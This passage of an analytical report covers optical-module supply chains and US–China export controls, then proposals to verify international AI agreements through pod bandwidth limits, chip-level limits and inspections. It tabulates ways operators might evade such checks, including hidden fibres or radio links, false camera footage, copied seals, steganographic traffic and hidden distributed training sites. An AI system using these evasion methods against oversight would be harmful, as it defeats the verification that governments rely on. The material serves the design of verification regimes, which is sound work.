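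Prices are a poor measure of the controls' effect. The Next Web reports that a six-inch wafer cost roughly $1,400 before the controls and about $5,000 in June 2026, but AXT's average price probably rose much less. Its indium phosphide revenue grew about fourfold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while its capacity roughly doubled, so higher prices, larger wafers and fuller use of its furnaces together account for only about a twofold increase. AXT was only starting pilot production of six-inch wafers, so the quoted price may reflect a small part of the market where supply was unusually tight.

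Laser makers can also afford very high wafer prices. If each good laser uses a square millimetre of wafer, including waste, the reported increase raises its material cost from 8 cents to 28 cents. That adds less than $2 to a module with eight lasers, which might sell for $450. Laser makers will therefore bid prices up a long way to avoid going without, even if the shortage is small, and the main danger of licensing for them is that wafers don't arrive.

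### Coherent and the checks of June 2026

Coherent's losses are harder to estimate than AXT's. The Next Web reports that Coherent warned of a shortage in 2026 and that its chief executive raised the licensing delays in China during a visit by American business leaders. But Western laser makers also buy wafers from Sumitomo and JX in Japan. The licensing may have slowed some production, but the market for data-centre optics still doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, a period that includes the months without permits.

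The Next Web also reported in June 2026 that China had tightened its checks on indium phosphide exports, describing slow approvals but no new regulation. Any tightening is hard to see in AXT's results. In early August, AXT expected $66 million in third-quarter revenue from orders that already had a permit or did not need one, and its revenue for the quarter was $73.4 million. But much of that revenue came from Chinese buyers, so exports could still have suffered.

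The licence requirement was still in force in late 2026, but permits were being issued. CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026), a summary of brokers' research, says AXT had largely secured the permits it needed for the fourth quarter, when it expected about $90 million in revenue. Customers were waiting more than nine months for deliveries.

Foreign buyers have responded partly by investing in AXT, the supplier that China controls. Coherent prepaid AXT $25.4 million for wafers. Lumentum paid $43.5 million to reserve capacity under an agreement that runs through 2031, and will owe the same amount later. AXT also raised about $632 million from a share offering, partly to expand its Beijing factory. Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei* describes a further investment of at least $285 million in the Chinese subsidiary. These payments will increase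 supply, but Coherent and Lumentum will still need Chinese permits to receive what they have paid for.

### Rare earths and isolators

Rare earths give China a second source of leverage. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven of these elements, including terbium, gadolinium and yttrium. Some of the seven are ingredients of the magnetic crystals in optical isolators.

In an isolator, the magnetised crystal turns the light's polarisation (the direction in which its waves vibrate) by 45 degrees. Reflected light turns another 45 degrees in the same direction on its way back, so a filter in front of the laser blocks it. The crystals for data-centre wavelengths are usually garnets containing iron, bismuth and rare earths. China also controls exports of some forms of bismuth under the February 2025 rule.

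Cignal AI warns that these controls could cut off isolators. That is plausible in the short term, but the industry needs very little material. If each module has four isolators and each isolator contains half a cubic millimetre of crystal, the 42 million fast modules shipped in 2025 needed about 600 kilograms of finished crystal. Even if manufacturers waste most of what they grow, buyers could store several years' supply in one room. Coherent and the Japanese company Granopt already make such crystals outside China.

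A sudden stop in supply could still do serious damage if manufacturers had not stockpiled the purified elements. China also assembles many of the finished isolators, and replacing that work would probably take longer than finding the rare earths elsewhere.

### The American plan to bar Chinese modules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and companies that the US government considers a security threat. New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) notes that the FCC has recently added foreign-made drones, routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

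In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a similar measure for new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Investors immediately sold shares in Chinese suppliers, whose market value fell by US$19.1 billion, according to Li (2026), *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16%, while Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell gained 8 to 10%, according to The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*.

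In September, Kwon reported that the FCC's final equipment rules had left out transceivers. Lee and Cheng (2026) reported the same in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. The rules appear to be an order that the FCC (2026) adopted in July to close what it calls the "component part loophole". The loophole let other manufacturers put a Covered List company's parts in new products, even though that company could not sell new devices of its own. The order bans this for "logic-bearing" parts, meaning parts that process information.

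If so, the FCC settled these rules before Reuters reported the transceiver plan, and the fact that they don't mention transceivers is weak evidence that the FCC had dropped the plan. The order could even strengthen a later ban. If the FCC put Innolight on the list, the order might also keep its modules out of other companies' new equipment, which would make relabelling harder.

### Microsoft's lobbying and the latest position

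AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters story, reported in November that Microsoft and a few other companies had met White House officials to warn about supplies. Their trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, had asked the FCC on 13 August not to list transceivers. Its general counsel, John Miller, said a ban could nearly halt data-centre construction and leave already-purchased AI chips unused.

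The government was considering a narrower ban on only 3,200 Gb/s modules. Manufacturers do not expect to make these in volume until 2028, with widespread installation in 2029. That would give Coherent, Lumentum and other suppliers time to expand. Innolight could still lose a large future market, because Cignal AI expects it to be a leading maker of these modules.

A broader definition of "new" would take effect much sooner. Manufacturers regularly revise their 800 and 1,600 Gb/s modules to cut costs or use different parts, and Cignal AI thinks regulators would count these revisions as new models. Modules the FCC has already authorised might remain on sale, according to TrendForce, as reported by I-Connect007.

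The most recent Reuters report (18 November), published by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), says the plan was going ahead, though the administration could still shelve it. Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had joined Microsoft at the White House meeting. Executives told officials that US companies might need up to a decade to comply.

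A decade seems too pessimistic for a ban limited to new models, because companies lobbying against a rule have an interest in giving a high figure and a module generation lasts only a few years. Counterpoint Research's figure of 12 to 24 months for replacing the Chinese makers' volume is a minimum.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in September to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems. It would affect far fewer modules than a ban on using them in commercial data centres.

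### The security argument

Supporters of a ban fear that China could use modules to steal data, install malware or shut down American data centres. They also want to avoid repeating the experience with Huawei, whose equipment US telephone companies had to remove. The House Select Committee on China argues that Innolight should not be "wiring America's data centres" because the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

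Cignal AI sees no real security risk in Chinese transceivers, because a transceiver cannot store or analyse data moving so fast and the switch that manages the transceiver is not Chinese. Many large cloud companies also encrypt the data with MACsec, a standard for Ethernet links, before it reaches the transceiver.

This is a strong argument against the fear of data theft, but it does less to rule out sabotage. A module contains a small controller with its own software, and a hidden instruction could in principle make the module fail on a certain date without storing or reading any data. Encryption would not prevent that. Neither side of the debate has cited a known case. Operators could reduce the risk by inspecting the software and buying from several suppliers.

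A ban on new models would also do little to reduce the risk of sabotage in the near term, because it would leave millions of existing Chinese modules in place. It makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, which is how TrendForce interprets the proposal.

### Why an import ban would not limit Chinese clusters

The FCC's planned import ban is meant to protect American data centres. It would not take any modules away from Chinese AI developers, and could make modules cheaper in China. Innolight earned about 62% of its revenue from the United States in early 2026. If it sold the same share of its roughly 11 million fast modules a year there, a complete ban would force it to find other buyers for nearly 7 million of them. At 18 modules per accelerator, Huawei's estimated 2025 output of 200,000 accelerators needs only 3.6 million.

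American cloud companies would suffer first because they can't use much more expensive equipment without the modules. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs around $3.1 billion at the $31,000 price from the Super Micro case, and its modules cost less than $160 million. If the accelerators lose their value evenly over five years, each month they sit unused costs about $52 million. A three-month delay would cost about as much as all the optics, before counting lost business and the empty building.

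The ban would also hurt some of the Western suppliers whose shares rose in August. Marvell and Lumentum sell parts to Innolight and Eoptolink, and would lose those sales until other companies made more modules. Investors may have expected the two suppliers to win back the business at better prices, or assumed that any shortage would make all optical companies more profitable.

The loss would be small for China as a whole. Innolight's American sales were about 12 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of roughly $7 billion, while China exports well over $3 trillion of goods a year. According to a Bloomberg analysis cited by The Next Web, a ban would strain the trade truce but barely affect total Chinese exports. The companies are far more exposed: Eoptolink now earns 96% of its revenue from exports.

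### What each side could withhold

The table gives rough estimates for a sudden stop, based on the supply figures and replacement times in earlier sections. "Replacement" means getting back to roughly the present volume.

| Measure | First companies affected | Time before shortages appear | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China stops indium phosphide exports | Western laser makers | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Two and a half to four years |
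| China stops module exports to the United States | American cloud companies | Weeks | More than two years |
| China stops exports of isolators and other passive parts | Module makers outside China | A few months | Perhaps one to two years |
| The United States stops signal processors | Innolight, Eoptolink and their American customers | Weeks to months | One to three years using other designs; longer for equivalent chips |
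| The United States and Japan stop the fastest lasers | The same companies | A few months | One to two years for most uses |

AXT has about 36% of the world wafer market, but around half of its sales are already inside China, so a complete export stop would remove about 18% of world supply from foreign buyers. Sumitomo has about 42% of the market, and its planned 40% expansion would add the equivalent of about 17% of current world supply. That would almost fill the gap in two and a half to three years if demand stayed flat. But demand is growing quickly and there is less spare capacity than in early 2025, so another five-month stop would probably hurt more than the first.

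China could also restrict the supply of indium, but the metal is much easier to replace than the skill of growing usable crystals. The Next Web puts China's share of indium production at around 70% and treats this as the basis of its power over the market. The wafer industry uses little indium, however. The three largest producers can make 1.3 million wafers a year, which would take less than 100 tonnes even if they lost 70% of each crystal to waste. World production is about 1,000 tonnes a year, so the 300 tonnes from other countries would be enough for Sumitomo and JX if the display industry, the largest user, did not outbid them.

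### How a retaliation might unfold

Cignal AI calls an exchange of such measures mutually destructive, but its account suggests the damage would be uneven. It says the United States has limited leverage over optics and could not respond effectively if China withheld key components. A US ban on signal processors and a Chinese ban on module exports would both first reduce the number of modules reaching American data centres. Chinese clusters use fewer of the fastest modules, and Huawei can build links without signal processors.

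China has its own reasons not to stop all wafer exports. Lumentum and Coherent make some of their lasers on Chinese wafers and sell some of those lasers to Chinese module makers. If the exports stopped, Chinese module makers such as Innolight and Eoptolink could run short of lasers within months. Licensing lets Beijing choose which buyers to supply and quickly ease the restrictions if its own exporters suffer. This may be why China has used licences instead of a ban.

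China has not yet responded to the transceiver proposal with a measure aimed at optics. On the day the Chinese suppliers' shares fell in August, it announced case-by-case checks on drone exports to the United States, a security review of imported printing software and office equipment, and sanctions on six American organisations. It also banned Compliance Testing LLC from doing business in China because of the company's work with the FCC. China presented these measures as a response to earlier American restrictions, so their timing doesn't show how it would respond to a ban on modules.

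The threat of retaliation may already be affecting American policy. According to Cignal AI, the Commerce Department shelved an earlier restriction on Chinese data-centre equipment after the two countries agreed a trade truce in October 2025. At the White House meeting in 2026, US companies warned that China might stop indium phosphide exports if the FCC went ahead. The proposed 3,200 Gb/s threshold would delay most of the disruption until 2028 or later, giving Beijing less reason to retaliate immediately.

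China could respond to a US control on signal processors or lasers the same way it could respond to an import ban. It would not need a new law, because it could slow the permits that Coherent and Lumentum already need. The United States could build up wafer stocks and help Sumitomo and JX expand before announcing such a control, but this would take years, during which Chinese module makers could stockpile signal processors.

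## Bandwidth limits in agreements between states

States that agree to limit one another can leave accelerators in place and restrict how operators connect them, without denying anyone parts. The most detailed proposal is the pod limit mentioned earlier, which allows fast links within a small group of accelerators (a pod) but only a very slow link to everything outside, so that pods can run models but not train large ones together.

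### How low the limit has to be

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates a bandwidth limit from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. It assumes pods of 128 H100s, the number Meta used for each copy of the model. In ordinary training, a pod would have to send about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s. A pod used only for inference needs about 85 KB/s, because it reads roughly 40,000 tokens a second and each token takes at most 17 bits. Training therefore needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

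Low-communication training narrows that gap. The proposal assumes that developers could exchange updates a hundred times less often and compress each one a hundredfold, which would cut the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. It sets the limit for the whole pod at 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction, just above what inference needs. This limit is meant to slow training a hundredfold even for a developer with very good low-communication methods.

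The result is similar with the compression achieved in the Covenant run. The earlier 400-billion-parameter example would produce updates of about 11 GB, and a pod would need a day to send each one. Training would take about 150 times as long if the pods exchanged updates every 100 steps, and about 30 times as long if they did so every 500 steps. To avoid waiting, each pod would have to train alone for about 15,000 steps between exchanges, far longer than in the experiments described earlier.

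Loading the Llama model would also take about 75 days under a 1 Mb/s limit. The proposal would therefore let operators switch to a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could use those periods to exchange updates, with about 29,000 training steps in between. Training this way would probably work badly, but it is untested. Inspectors could prevent it by allowing high speeds only for incoming traffic, since loading a model doesn't require sending one out.

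### Limits built into the chip

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed building the limit into accelerators as a "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues explain that each chip would exchange data at high speed only with chips that the manufacturer had assigned to the same pod. Protected circuits would check the chip's software and connections, and disable the chip if someone changed them. In a more flexible design, a regulator could adjust how many other chips each one may connect to.

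Encryption could enforce either design. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends, and only chips with the right keys could read it. Nvidia's H100 can already encrypt the data it exchanges with the server's main processor, but its NVLink connections would probably need similar circuits.

A limit built into a chip moves with the chip, but it would not cover the millions of accelerators already in use. Each state would also have to trust chips designed in the other's country. Operators need to replace broken chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an unsolved problem. A cheater might need to compromise only a few chips, because each pod can add up its own gradients and send the totals through a single device.

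The threshold of a bandwidth limit matters as much as its mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal, from a BIS request for comment, to limit communication outside a pod to 1 GB/s. If that limit applied to each chip, a pod of 128 chips could send about a million times as much data as the 1 Mb/s limit allows. Ordinary training in the worked example would take about twice as long, and low-communication training would hardly slow down.

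### What inspectors would look at

States could instead impose the limit with network equipment, which works with existing chips. The pod's only outside link would run through a device with a physical switch between low and high speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take less than two years to develop.

Inspectors would have far less to count, because they would check what crosses the boundary of each pod and could ignore the wiring inside. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators can contain 57,000 optical modules but only 128 pods of 128 accelerators each.

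| Item | What inspectors would check | How an operator might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Only the approved link leaves the pod | A hidden fibre or radio |
| Switches | The speed setting, and whether the device matches an approved design | A device that runs faster than its setting |
| Cameras | Nobody rewires the pod between visits | Blind spots or false footage |
| Seals | Doors and unused ports have stayed closed | Copied seals |
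| Traffic records | The data matches the declared work | Messages hidden in normal output |

The proposal includes random visits, cameras and supervision of the equipment's supply chain. Seals would be a natural addition, since nuclear inspectors already use them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors should aim to make tampering evident rather than impossible, as in nuclear inspections.

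### Why fibres are easier to check than software

An inspector can see where a fibre goes, and an unplugged fibre carries no data, regardless of what software is running. Inspecting the fibres also reveals nothing about the operator's models, code or training data, which rival states would be reluctant to show each other. By contrast, an operator can change software in seconds, and an inspector who queries a computer about what it is running has to rely on that computer's output.

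Traffic records can also rely partly on physical checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to record all data entering or leaving a data centre. The device turns the data into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. Passive splitters, which divert some of the light in a fibre, let each side monitor the other's equipment without interfering with it.

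The operator stores the original data. Inspectors later choose records at random, and a secure facility checks whether the declared work would have produced them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Cankaya and colleagues would put the device at the edge of the data centre, where it could make the results of secret training hard to get out but would not stop the training. Recording traffic at each pod's boundary as well would take little storage, because a 1 Mb/s link carries at most 11 GB a day in each direction.

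### Hidden links and later changes

One hidden connection could defeat the arrangement. An 800 Gb/s fibre carries 800,000 times as much data as the limit allows. Even a 500 Mb/s radio link, about the speed of a 5G phone, would provide nearly five times the bandwidth the assumed low-communication run needs. The proposal therefore suggests putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

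Operators could also hide data in permitted traffic. A model's output can vary slightly between runs, so inspectors have to accept small differences, and an operator can encode data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 Mb/s this way, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. That is about 26 kb/s for each group of 128 GPUs, or a fortieth of the pod limit. Checking traffic records could therefore tighten the limit considerably, even if it missed some hidden messages.

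A limit that depends on cables and switches is also easy to reverse. This helps if states later decide that large training runs are safe, but a government could also leave the agreement and quickly reconnect its pods. Inspectors could slow the reconnection by storing the optical modules elsewhere. A million accelerators would need about 3.5 million modules, roughly a month of world production of fast modules in 2025. Chinese companies make most of these modules, so removing them would probably delay the United States more than China.

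### Does low-communication training defeat the limit?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who trains across hidden sites for up to two years. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s. The table gives the cheapest hardware Rahman found for a run of 10²⁵ operations.

| Internet speed at each site | Hidden sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
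| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

A limit of 100 Mb/s would be useless against a wealthy developer. But cutting the speed from 100 to 10 Mb/s raises the cost 90-fold, and the pod limit is lower still, at 1 Mb/s. The figure for 34 sites is more reliable than the one for 3,082, because the experiments behind the estimates used at most 16 copies of an AI model training together.

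Rahman rates bandwidth caps as ineffective against states, but that rating applies to caps on the internet connections of hidden sites, which inspectors cannot enforce because they do not know about the sites. Inspectors could limit the bandwidth of a declared pod that they visit and film.

Better training methods could also undermine the 1 Mb/s limit on declared pods. If developers cut the bandwidth they need by another factor of a hundred, pods could train together at nearly full speed within the limit. Dividing the model's layers among pods looks like a less promising way to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that 128 pods working this way would process about 1,250 tokens a second even with hundredfold compression, about 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama.

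States could respond by lowering the limit, but inference already needs about two-thirds of it. Operators could make room for a lower limit by compressing their text. According to the proposal, tokens could shrink from 17 bits to less than one, which would allow a limit of about 60 kb/s.

They could also make the pods smaller, which would limit what each pod can do alone. Rahman notes that a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the speed in the worked example, an isolated pod of 128 H100s would take seven and a half months to reach that level, and a pod of 128 Blackwell GPUs would take about three months. A pod of 16 H100s would take five years.

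### The effect on models in use

Smaller pods make large models harder to run. At 16-bit precision, Llama 3.1 405B needs more memory than eight H100s have. It fits on sixteen, but larger groups run such models more efficiently. Smaller pods reduce efficiency even more for models that spread their experts over many accelerators.

A limit of 128 chips would also be lower than the number of chips in systems that companies already sell or plan to sell. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 accelerators in one scale-up network, and Nvidia plans to join 576. Counting chips would favour the United States, because 128 Blackwell GPUs have about three times the computing power of 128 Ascend 910Cs. China would have good reason to insist on a limit based on computing power instead.

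The limit of 1 Mb/s may already be too low for fast text services. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a large inference cluster generates 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, which comes to 4.4 Mb/s without compression for a pod of 128 GPUs. Commercial services also send customers about 200 bytes of formatting with each token, so operators would have to add that formatting outside the pod.

Images and video are a bigger problem. A 1-megabyte image would occupy the pod's entire outgoing link for eight seconds. The pod proposal suggests limiting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely.

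The limit would slow reinforcement learning less, because thousands of pods could generate attempts at tasks and send them as text to one well-connected cluster, permitted or hidden, that trains on them.

### Limiting links or counting chips

The draft treaty relies mainly on counting chips. It would require states to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold itself depends only on computing power, but link speed helps determine which chips count as one cluster, and one criterion is a bandwidth of more than 25 Gb/s between nodes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also favors limits based on computing power. It considers link speed useful for secondary checks but too complex and variable to be the main threshold.

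A chip register still works if training methods change, and it can help reveal hidden sites because missing chips leave a gap in the records. But it cannot show what registered chips are doing. An operator could use 100,000 accelerators to answer questions one month and to train a new model the next. Limiting the bandwidth between chips would make that switch harder, so states could keep many more chips for ordinary use than would be safe under a limit on chip numbers alone.

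If states could agree on only one measure, a chip register would probably be more useful than a bandwidth limit, because inspectors can't limit the links of chips they haven't found. The register would have to be very accurate, because Rahman's 34 hidden sites contain only 544 accelerators, less than a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers have brought into China.

Rahman also recommends registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Older chips such as the A100 have a lot of memory for their computing power, so a site can hold a large model while staying below a limit based on computing power alone. The memory rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ run by about half. Rahman would combine it with whistleblower rewards and short-notice inspections, because hundreds of sites need many staff, any of whom could report the project.

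### What exists so far

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, limits based on network equipment as a near-term option, and limits inside the chip as speculative. None of the proposals reports a working pod limit.

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their traffic recorder only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 Mb/s. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Other researchers have built equipment that removes some kinds of hidden messages from traffic at 100 Gb/s.

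*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the traffic between accelerators instead of restricting it. States could then allow large clusters for approved work. But researchers do not yet have a way to prove from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they discuss "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

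Engineers could run a first trial of pod limits with existing chips by connecting a few groups of accelerators through 1 Mb/s links and trying to train a model across them. They could then compare the measured slowdown with the calculated hundredfold one.
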